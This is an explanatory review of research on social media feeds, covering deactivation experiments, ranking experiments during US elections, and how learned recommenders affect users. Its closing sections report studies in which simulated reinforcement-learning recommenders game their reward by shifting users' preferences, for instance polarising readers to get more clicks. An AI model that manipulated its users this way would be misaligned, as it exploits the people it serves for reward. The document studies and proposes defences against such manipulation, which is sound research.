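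Blocking an app for good may not be necessary if temptation passes quickly. Some apps make users wait briefly before they can continue, so that they decide more calmly. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* tested one such app in a randomised trial and found that users reported less problematic smartphone use than a control group. Their confidence that they could regulate their own use rose no more than the control group's, so the app may have helped them in the moment without teaching them much about regulating their use themselves.

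### Switching off Facebook and Instagram

Limits and payments show whether people want to use an app less, while deactivation experiments test whether they feel better without it. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports an early deactivation experiment in which Facebook users left the site for four weeks. Their score on an index of well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average).

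The largest such study took place before the 2020 American election. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% got $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The rest got $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone deactivated for at least a week. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks.

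The Facebook group's emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations and the Instagram group's by 0.041. The Instagram result lost statistical significance when the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. Both effects are small. The Facebook effect would move a person from the 50th percentile of emotional state to the 52.4th. It is about 22% as large as the average benefit of psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy, and the Instagram effect is about 15% as large.

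Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate for any other group. The researchers hadn't specified this comparison in advance, and the difference between groups falls just short of statistical significance. The benefit of leaving Facebook was larger for people over 35.

Phone data show that participants who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it on other apps. The experiment therefore compares Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and web browsing, and has little bearing on whether people would feel better with less screen time overall. It might have found a larger effect if participants had spent the freed time offline.

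Participants also knew that they had left, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study, which excluded anyone who demanded more than $25 a week to leave. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, although the outside academics had the final say on the analysis and Meta could not block the results. The study is also limited because each participant left while their friends stayed.

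### When users would pay for everyone to leave

A student who quits Instagram while her friends remain may miss parties, jokes and news. She would miss less if they all quit together. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025) that standard measures of a product's value overlook this difference. These measures count what people would give up to keep using an app, including what they would pay to avoid being left out, a harm that the app's popularity created.

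In their experiment, more than 1,000 American college students stated the lowest payment they would accept to go four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The students knew that the researchers might later draw an amount at random and offer it only to those whose answers implied that they would take it. This gave them a financial reason to answer honestly, because anyone who named an inflated price could miss out on a payment they would have been glad to accept.

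In their later account of the experiment, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report these average values among users of each app:

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves, others stay | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| Other participating students also asked to leave | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| All participating students on campus leave | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

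The sign changes in the last row because the average TikTok user, who wanted $55 to leave alone, would have paid $24 to have the whole group leave, themselves included. When students who didn't use the apps were included, the average payment rose to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do but would prefer that it didn't exist. As a check, they asked about a maps app, which has no social side, and only 5% of respondents wanted a world without it.

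Some of the results are harder to reconcile. Judging by the prices they gave, 60% of TikTok users placed a negative value on the app's presence on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Some people may like the idea of a month off with everyone else but not want to lose the app for ever. Fewer than half of Instagram users (46%) placed a negative value on that app, but 57% said they would prefer a world without it. The $6 average for Instagram is also modest. The participants were students, who live unusually close to the people they follow, so older users may be less trapped.

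The trap differs from the self-control problem because even a student with perfect self-control could be caught in it. She might deliberately open Instagram for ten minutes a day because her friends make their plans there. Among trapped Instagram users, 76% gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying, compared with 40% on TikTok, where feeds depend less on friends. Neither a daily limit nor less tempting videos would help such a student much.

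### Habit or addiction

None of these experiments diagnosed anyone. Neither the World Health Organization's classification nor the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, has an entry for social media addiction. The economists' definition of addiction is also much less strict than a clinician's would be.

Wendy Wood and Ian Anderson, who studied the Facebook redesign, think the word "addiction" does harm. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) summarises their survey of 380 American Instagram users. About 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that indicated a risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood suspect that news coverage explains part of the gap. Over three years, they found 4,383 American news articles that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". Among another 824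 users, those they prompted to think of their own use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and the app more.

Two percent of 380 people is about eight, so the estimate is rough. The participants' average age was 44, which Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025), considers the study's main limitation. She would like to see it repeated with people aged 12 to 30. Esther Rincón, another psychologist quoted there, accepts the distinction between habit and addiction but says clinicians do see very serious cases, including children who are failing at school. She adds that patients rarely come in complaining of Instagram. They usually have another problem, such as anxiety or depression, and the compulsive use emerges alongside it. Without an agreed diagnosis,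 researchers have to rely on questionnaires, and a different questionnaire could produce a different percentage.

The 2% and the 31% are compatible because the first is a share of people with a cluster of serious symptoms, and the second is a share of minutes, spread across many people who mostly overuse their phones without serious harm. Together they suggest that overuse is common and usually mild. Whether it is called a habit or an addiction matters for treatment, since a person with a habit may need only to turn off notifications or leave the phone in another room. The label matters less for judging the product, because a company can build a habit that its users would rather not have.

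### The dispute over adolescents

The experiments above enrolled only adults, but the most heated debate is about people under 18. Allcott and colleagues could not test in their trial how adolescents differ from adults, but they suggest that adolescents may form habits more easily and notice their own self-control problems less, and may also benefit more from the entertainment and social contact.

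People who blame social media for a decline in young people's mental health, such as the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, point to the timing of the decline. Between 2008 and 2022, scores on a standard measure of psychological distress worsened by 0.37 standard deviations among Americans aged 18 to 24. Many other things changed in those years, so the trend alone cannot identify a cause. A study cited by Allcott and colleagues provides better evidence. It found that students' mental health got worse after Facebook's gradual arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005. But Facebook had no news feed then, so a ranking algorithm did not cause that harm.

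Sceptics reply that the correlation between social media use and poor mental health is small, but such correlations may be an unreliable guide to the size of the effect. Applying the usual correlational methods to the election experiment's own data produced estimates that differed from the experimental results, in no consistent direction. A weak correlation could therefore conceal a larger effect or exaggerate a smaller one, which is a problem for anyone on either side who relies on such studies.

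Experiments that take one person at a time off feeds can't detect harm that comes from a whole age group being online. Studies of school phone restrictions come closer because the restrictions affect classmates together, and several have found improvements in well-being or academic performance. But the restrictions also remove games, private messages and the distraction of having a phone in class, so the gains can't be attributed to the absence of feeds alone.

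## Experiments that changed the ranking

Platforms compare rankings with A/B tests. Outsiders can run similar experiments by paying people to switch a setting or by giving them a browser extension that reorders their feed. These experiments isolate the effect of the ranking better than studies in which people leave an app, because everyone keeps the app and only the selection of posts differs.

A change in ranking can shift time spent, satisfaction with the posts and political attitudes by very different amounts, sometimes in opposite directions. Most research on attitudes measures affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political party and towards the other one. Participants usually rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100.

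### Chronological feeds

People spend less time on a feed that shows the newest posts first, on every platform with public results. Several companies told Cunningham and colleagues that users kept on roughly chronological feeds for months or years spent much less time there and returned less often. In one Facebook test, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed from 2016 onwards saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

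The most detailed results come from experiments that academics and Meta researchers ran together on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. In one, a team led by Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan moved randomly chosen volunteers to a chronological feed for three months. Cunningham and colleagues report how much less time these volunteers spent on the platforms, and the project's summary, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), reports how the content they saw changed.

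| Effect of the chronological feed | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | −20% | −10% |
| Political content | +15.2% | +4.8% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | +68.8% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil posts | −43% | no decrease |

Some of the lost time went to other feeds. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that participants on the chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. The volunteers were also unusually heavy users. Those who kept the normal feed spent 73% more time on it each day than the average American user.

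Untrustworthy content could rise in a chronological feed even if ranking by engagement promotes junk. Facebook's normal feed also lowers the scores of low-quality posts, and sorting by date can remove those penalties along with the engagement predictions. Twitter's chronological group likewise saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" tweets. Comparing a company's normal feed with a chronological one therefore tests its whole ranking system and can't isolate the effect of predicting engagement.

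### What Twitter's users said they wanted

People may spend more time on a feed without preferring what it shows them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Twitter with 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They then shuffled the two sets together and asked participants questions about every tweet.

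The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. People's choice of whom to follow can't explain these differences, since the newest tweets reflected that choice too.

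For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. They rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones overall, and rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 lower than the chronological political tweets. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the site.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline based on these answers. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not, and kept the top ten. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because the re-ranking removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, apparently because people dislike political hostility mainly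 when it is aimed at their own side.

When two tweets had the same score, the researchers put the less hostile one first instead of choosing at random. This small change made the timeline far less hostile without showing more content from the reader's own side. Both versions were simulated from a tiny pool of tweets, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had picked. A platform could search thousands of posts and might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

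Another audit of Twitter at around the same time also found that the ranking favoured emotional content, which strengthens the evidence for Twitter but not for Facebook or TikTok. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They reported how they felt just after reading each tweet, and those feelings may have faded within hours.

### Quality ratings and surveys in the ranking

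The simulated timeline used each user's actual survey answer for every tweet. A real platform collects only a few answers and has to predict most of them, and one company told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the answers people then gave. Five of the seven platforms at their workshop nevertheless used such surveys. Many platforms also use quality scores, which rate a post, for example as clickbait or spam, regardless of who sees it.

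The commercial argument for quality signals is that they help retain users. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer of these signals. After a month, they were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, engagement was lower at first but higher within months. Two companies are a small sample, but both results suggest that low-quality content can raise engagement at first and lower it later.

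Several platforms said that at least one of their predictions of users' survey answers correlated with long-term retention and that others did not, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on this. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question cut views of misinformation by 12%.

Survey answers also depend on the question. People respond differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others, and on a five-point scale they rarely rate anything below four. A platform can choose the wording that supports what it already wants to do. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked its "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

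Facebook also trained a model to predict which posts users would dislike, based on signals such as tapping the X in a post's corner, and added the predictions to its ranking. Users' ratings of posts as worth their time rose by 3.3%, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10%. Few people give such feedback, though. Facebook found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

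Satisfaction with a whole platform is harder to shift than opinions of single posts. Facebook's 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions" increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5% in one test. In later measurements, the effects were barely significant or not significant. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between those who had the new ranking and those who had gone six months without it. Instagram's experiment with hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but did not change general well-being.

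According to the workshop's participants, changes to ranking usually shift broad measures such as well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Much of the evidence they described is private, but the published experiments fit that range. But an average change of 1% across all users might be a 10% change for a tenth of them and no change for the rest.

### The 2020 election experiments

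Although the chronological feed changed what Facebook and Instagram users saw and how long they stayed, Guess's team found no significant effect on affective polarisation, polarisation over issues or political knowledge. Other experiments in the project also failed to change attitudes:

- Guess's team removed every reshared post from the feeds of randomly chosen users, in a study that Princeton SPIA (2023) describes as covering 23,000 people on Facebook. Untrustworthy content fell by 30.6%, and political news by more than half. Time spent fell by about 5%. Participants also knew less about the news, because reshares had brought them reliable reporting as well as junk.
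- *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment with 23,377 users, in which Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably.
- *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports a test that removed political ads for six weeks before the election, among 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. It found no detectable effect on polarisation or political knowledge.

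The main objection to the chronological experiment concerns its comparison group. During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's normal feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around this time. They argue that the published results made Facebook's algorithm look better at limiting misinformation than it usually was.

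But the emergency changes probably don't explain the whole difference. Guess's team found a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content in the normal feed than in the chronological one. If the measures had cut the normal feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment and left the chronological feed alone, the normal feed's share would still have been about 22% lower than the chronological feed's without them. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the drop covered only part of the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues claim only that a considerable part of the difference may come from the measures.

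Guess's team had warned in the original paper that the results might differ if Facebook's usual ranking were compared with something other than a chronological feed. That warning doesn't answer the objection that the usual ranking itself had changed. The team replied in an online letter to *Science*, which had published the study. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming. Wagner had earlier called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

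For the results on attitudes, the emergency measures matter less than the size of effect the experiments could detect. Cunningham (2023), who also led the workshop paper, points out that three of the experiments could rule out only effects on affective polarisation larger than about 0.03 standard deviations, measured after an average of about six weeks. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* compares this with a nationwide rise of 1.1 standard deviations. An effect of 0.03 every six weeks would add up to that rise in under five years if it kept accumulating. Nobody has shown that it does, and Cunningham gives other reasons to doubt that social media was a major cause of the rise, but the null results can't settle the question.

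The experiments also could not test how ranking changes what people post. A volunteer with a chronological feed still saw posts by people writing for the algorithm, and still had friends whose feeds were ranked. Munger, in his newsletter *Never Met a Science*, adds that no such experiment can undo the platform's history. He objects to treating "no effect" as the default assumption. His objection is reasonable, but it leaves the size of any effect unknown.

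### Reordering hostile posts

Sorting a feed by date changes many things at once, whereas a more targeted experiment moves only the posts that seem most likely to cause harm. Piccardi and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment on X without the company's help in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which *Science* published in 2025. Their browser extension raised or lowered posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence.

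Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a 100-point thermometer before and after the ten-day experiment. Moving the hostile posts down reduced affective polarisation by about 2 points, and moving them up increased it. An effect in both directions is good evidence that the posts caused the change. Ten days is too short to show whether the effect lasts.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test during the 2024 election, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings for six months. The extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds at the same time. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another also demoted insults and moral outrage. The other three added news from reliable sources, posts that challenge stereotypes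 of Democrats and Republicans, or political posts that both sides would probably like.

Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points on the thermometer. Americans' affective polarisation has risen by about 0.6 points a year over recent decades, so this would reverse roughly two and a half years of that rise. Two rankings had significant effects on their own. The one that also demoted insults and outrage reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations, and the one that added news reduced it by 0.044. Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other side, news knowledge or well-being.

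The pooled result is borderline evidence of a change. It was statistically significant at the usual threshold, but it was one of ten main outcomes, and testing many outcomes makes a chance result more likely. However, the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, and the effect was close to what Piccardi and colleagues had found on X. The reduction in polarisation is therefore one of the few effects on attitudes to appear in more than one experiment. It is also about the same size as the effects that the 2020 experiments were too small to rule out.

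Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. The rise suggests that X's ranking wasn't already maximising time spent, since outsiders with a browser extension were able to increase it. Stray and colleagues conclude that a feed can sometimes become less divisive without the company losing any attention. The evidence for this comes from one platform and only from desktop use, because the extension couldn't alter or record activity in phone apps.

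The new feeds worsened a combined measure of users' experiences on the platforms by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline came mainly from the ranking that added news (0.068) and the one that challenged stereotypes (0.064). Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that negative news is upsetting and that the added posts may have displaced ones people valued. The ranking that added news reduced polarisation the most but also worsened users' experience the most, so a company that judged it by satisfaction alone would have dropped it.

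In *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues describe a 28-day experiment during the 2024 election in which people read X through an app that could hide political leaders' posts. They report that hiding these posts made people less susceptible to misinformation and less likely to share content from unreliable sources. About half of the 1,214 participants dropped out, so the experiment needs to be repeated with a lower dropout rate.

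### YouTube and the "rabbit hole"

The best-known accusation against recommendations is that YouTube leads viewers step by step from ordinary political videos to extreme ones. Researchers can look for this "rabbit hole" with automated accounts that play a chosen set of videos, follow the recommendations and record where they lead. This shows what YouTube would offer a viewer who behaved like the software, but not how many people behave that way.

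The evidence is mostly against a strong version of the claim. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that studies of YouTube's algorithm have found little sign of "filter bubbles", in which people see mostly what they already agree with. Milli and colleagues cite research showing that people often reach extreme channels through their own subscriptions or links from other websites. Many of those viewers, then, were already looking for such videos.

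A 2025 experiment that manipulated recommendations on a simulated YouTube also found that short exposure to filter-bubble recommendations had limited effects on polarisation. Stray and colleagues, who cite it, caution that results from simulated platforms may not carry over to real ones. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), by contrast, reports a controlled experiment, also outside a real platform, in which a personalised ranking that rewarded engagement increased the consumption of ideologically extreme content.

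The research on subscriptions doesn't rule out earlier influence by the algorithm, because someone may have subscribed to a channel after YouTube recommended it. A study that records only how viewers reached a video would then attribute to the viewer a choice that the algorithm had prompted months earlier.

### Turning X's algorithm on

Gauthier and colleagues found evidence of this process on X. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

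Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on the same attitudes, even though that part of the experiment had three times as many participants. Neither change affected well-being, affective polarisation or which party people supported.

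X's ranked feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1% against 14.6%) and fewer posts from news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%). People who switched to the ranked feed also began to follow conservative activists. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds would have contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't switched. Users still follow these accounts after turning the algorithm off, which could explain why turning it off had so little effect.

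The same explanation might apply to the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, whose users had already spent years with ranked feeds. If so, those experiments tested whether the effects of ranking go away within three months, not whether ranking had any effect in the first place. But people who had chosen X's chronological feed may respond differently. They were older and more educated than the others, and more of them used X for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, though the researchers can't rule out differences in personality.

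The shift in attitudes has so far appeared in only one experiment, on one platform, and mostly among Republicans and independents. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the site, but the study didn't measure whether readers' opinions changed. Nobody has yet published a comparable experiment that turns on the algorithm for Facebook, TikTok or YouTube users who had been without it. Such users are hard to find because a ranked feed is usually the default.

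## How a recommender can learn to change its users

The experiment on X suggests that a feed can accidentally alter the behaviour it later learns from. Software that learns to raise engagement over weeks or months might also do this systematically, because some changes in a user bring more clicks later. This incentive is easy to show in theory, but there is much less evidence that any deployed feed systematically changes its users in this way.

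### From the next click to the next month

A recommender that predicts the next click makes each choice separately. Its decision to show a video doesn't depend on whether the video will leave the viewer bored with a topic or hooked on it.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time, can take such later effects into account. Four terms describe the problem:

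- The state is what the system knows about the user at a given moment, usually a record of recent items and the user's responses.
- The action is the item, or list of items, that the system shows next.
- The reward, which training pushes the system to increase, might be 1 for a click and 0 for no click.
- The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

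The system learns to maximise the discounted total

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. If γ is 0, only the next click counts, and engineers call the system myopic. If γ is 0.9, a click ten steps away counts about a third as much as a click now. Sparr illustrates the difference with the video game Pac-Man, in which eating a power pellet earns few points but lets the player eat the ghosts, which are worth many.

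In a feed, the equivalent of the power pellet can be a change in the user. Suppose that item A earns 0.6 clicks on average every time the system shows it. Item B earns only 0.3 the first time, but it changes the user's tastes, so that B earns 0.9 every time after that. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − γ), the totals are:

Always A: 0.6/(1 − γ)

Always B: 0.3 + 0.9γ/(1 − γ)

B wins if the second total is larger. Multiplying both by (1 − γ) gives

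0.3(1 − γ) + 0.9γ > 0.6

0.3 + 0.6γ > 0.6

γ > 0.5

A myopic system shows A, because 0.6 is more than 0.3. At γ = 0.9 the totals are 6 for A and 8.4 for B, so a system that has learned how this user responds shows B. The calculation is the same whether B is a language course or a conspiracy theory, and it does not account for whether the user wanted to change.

Real tastes rarely change after one video. If B changes the user's taste only after k showings, the system loses 0.3 clicks at each of those steps and gains 0.3 at every later one. The gain outweighs the loss when γᵏ > 0.5. For a change that takes 30 showings, γ has to be above 0.977, so a system benefits from slow changes only if it weights later clicks almost as heavily as immediate ones.

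### Incentives that a training method can reveal

A recommender can gain from changing its users even when its only goal is accurate prediction. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that such a system can improve either by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. They call the second "auto-induced distributional shift", a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes. For example, users' interests might narrow, or the users who are hard to predict might leave.

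"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" distinguishes between an incentive being present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is revealed if the training method allows the system to learn the behaviour, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the trained system actually behaves that way. A myopic recommender may never learn to change its users, even where doing so would improve its performance. The danger is that engineers could reveal the incentive without noticing, by switching to a new training method while keeping the same goal.

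To test for this, Krueger and colleagues built a small game in which a learner plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting earns 0.5 more in the current round but loses 1 in the next. A learner that counts only the current round should defect, and under ordinary training it did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners then often cooperated, giving up reward in the current round for more in the next. Each learner still trained only on the current round, but those that happened to cooperate scored higher when population-based training compared them, so they were copied.

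Another simulation modelled a news recommender. Showing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic, and how often readers came back depended on how well the top article suited them. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Within a few hundred steps, typically only one type of reader was left. The extra change appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate, so a weak system might pass a safety check that a stronger version of it would fail. The simulation shows that the training method can make shifts in readers' interests larger, but not that real readers shift in this way, because the shifts were built in.

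One remedy, which Krueger and colleagues call context swapping, moves each learner between separate copies of the environment, so that when a learner changes one copy, a different learner gets the later benefit. This largely worked in the game but failed in the news simulation.

A company's A/B tests somewhat resemble the outer process in these experiments. The company keeps whichever version did best, even if it did so by changing the people in its test group. But a company compares few versions, and in a test that lasts a week or two, changing users helps a version only if it improves the results within that time.

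### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study recommenders designed to plan ahead. Such a system is meant to earn reward by recommending items that the user likes and clicks on. It can also earn reward by recommending items that change the user's opinions so that the user clicks more on later items. User tampering is "learnable" if recommendations can increase reward in this second way. A system "exploits" it if it makes a recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations did not change users' preferences.

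In a test on simulated news readers, the system made 30 recommendations to each reader, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earned a reward of 1 for every click, and its discount factor, γ, was 0.999. A strongly left-wing reader began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Each right-wing article shown to left-wing readers tended to raise their chance of clicking on left-wing articles, up to a ceiling of 75%. Right-wing readers responded to left-wing articles in the same way.

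For roughly the first quarter of a left-wing reader's session, the system showed mostly left-wing and centrist articles, which allowed it to identify the reader's leaning. For the next quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which the reader seldom clicked on. By the second half the reader was more partisan, and the system showed left-wing articles to get clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It did not use this strategy on centrists, because showing them opposing views gained nothing. The strategy also worked on simulated readers who had not appeared in training.

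Kasirzadeh and Evans built a backlash effect into their simulation, citing research in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarised. The simulation shows that a standard algorithm will find and use such an effect if there is one. It can't show how strong the effect is in real people. A large Facebook experiment that cut posts from like-minded sources by a third found no detectable change in attitudes.

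Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the system with a crude rule that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck to whichever source had received the most clicks per showing. The rule got about as many clicks as the system. They think this makes their finding more worrying, because training kept producing the manipulative strategy although a mostly harmless one was available. The result also means that tampering gained very little here, so a company that noticed it could have avoided it and lost almost no clicks.

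A company could also do this on purpose. In a thesis that builds on an earlier version of this work, Sparr trained simulated recommenders with rewards designed to make users either more or less polarised. Sparr says the thesis is not meant to prove that such manipulation is happening, or even that current methods make it possible.

### Forecasting and penalising preference shifts

If the reward ignores changes in users' preferences, one solution is to make the reward account for them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way for a company to do this before it releases a new recommender.

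A company can observe its users' choices but not their preferences, so Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to predict choices from records of what users saw and chose. The network outputs an estimate of the user's current preferences, which a fixed formula turns into the probability of choosing each item. To forecast the effects of a new recommender, they give the network a user's history, let the recommender pick the next list, simulate a choice from it, add that choice to the history and repeat.

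They then compare the forecast with two "safe shifts", changes that the designers trust not to be especially harmful. In the first, the user's initial preferences don't change at all. In the second, the "natural" shift, preferences develop as they would if the user saw random items, which the researchers treat as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The penalised system is rewarded for engagement as usual, but also for how much the user would have valued the same items under the initial preferences and under the natural ones. It therefore gets less reward for showing items that the user would like only after the recommender had changed their preferences.

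In the simulation, some preferences made users more predictable and so easier to engage. The long-horizon system without a penalty drove users strongly towards one such region, and the myopic system did so more weakly. These are the average scores per user when the researchers gave the systems direct access to the simulated users:

| Value of the items chosen | Myopic, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon with penalty |
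|---|---|---|---|
| By the user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By the user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By the "natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead without a penalty raised engagement by almost a third, but users ended up with items that had no value judged by their original preferences. The penalty reversed this. Carroll and colleagues describe engagement as slightly lower with the penalty, but it fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below the myopic system's score and would be a substantial loss for a company that depends on advertising.

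A real company would have to rely on the network's forecasts, since it has no access to users' true preferences. When the researchers trained systems using these forecasts, the penalty still worked. But the forecasts overestimated the unpenalised system's total across the three measures, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. For the penalised system, the forecast of 15.15 was close to the true figure of 15.52. The forecasts still ranked the two systems correctly, but the large error was on the system that most needed checking. With real people, such an error would be hard to detect because nobody can observe their true preferences.

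### Which version of the user should count

The penalty also depends on which preferences the designers treat as safe. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that there may be no choice that works in general. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first scores −100 because he dislikes them, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores 100. A system that maximises the total over three or more steps will convert him, which he would object to beforehand but be grateful for afterwards.

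Most people would side with the original Bob. But if the videos taught him to cook, he and everyone else might welcome the change. The numbers would be the same in both cases, so someone has to judge which changes are legitimate.

Each obvious baseline has a problem. Judging outcomes by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the same rule keeps him one, and even pulls him back if he begins to have doubts. Judging by his final preferences rewards the system for shaping them. The "natural" path seems more neutral, but it assumes that people develop well when left alone, and teachers and therapists are useful because people often don't. A random feed also influences what people come to like.

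Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. Under the most cautious objective, the system may take an action only if every version of the user would be at least as well off as without the system. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.

The examples are tiny artificial worlds designed to make each rule fail, so they show only that no rule is right in every case. A rule can still be good enough for a particular feed. A woman who has asked to see no gambling content, for example, has supplied her own baseline for gambling. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people usually help one another acceptably without a theory of how selves change. A weaker form of the 2022 proposal is also still defensible, since a large departure from several baselines can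 be a reason to investigate a system even if none of them is a proper target.

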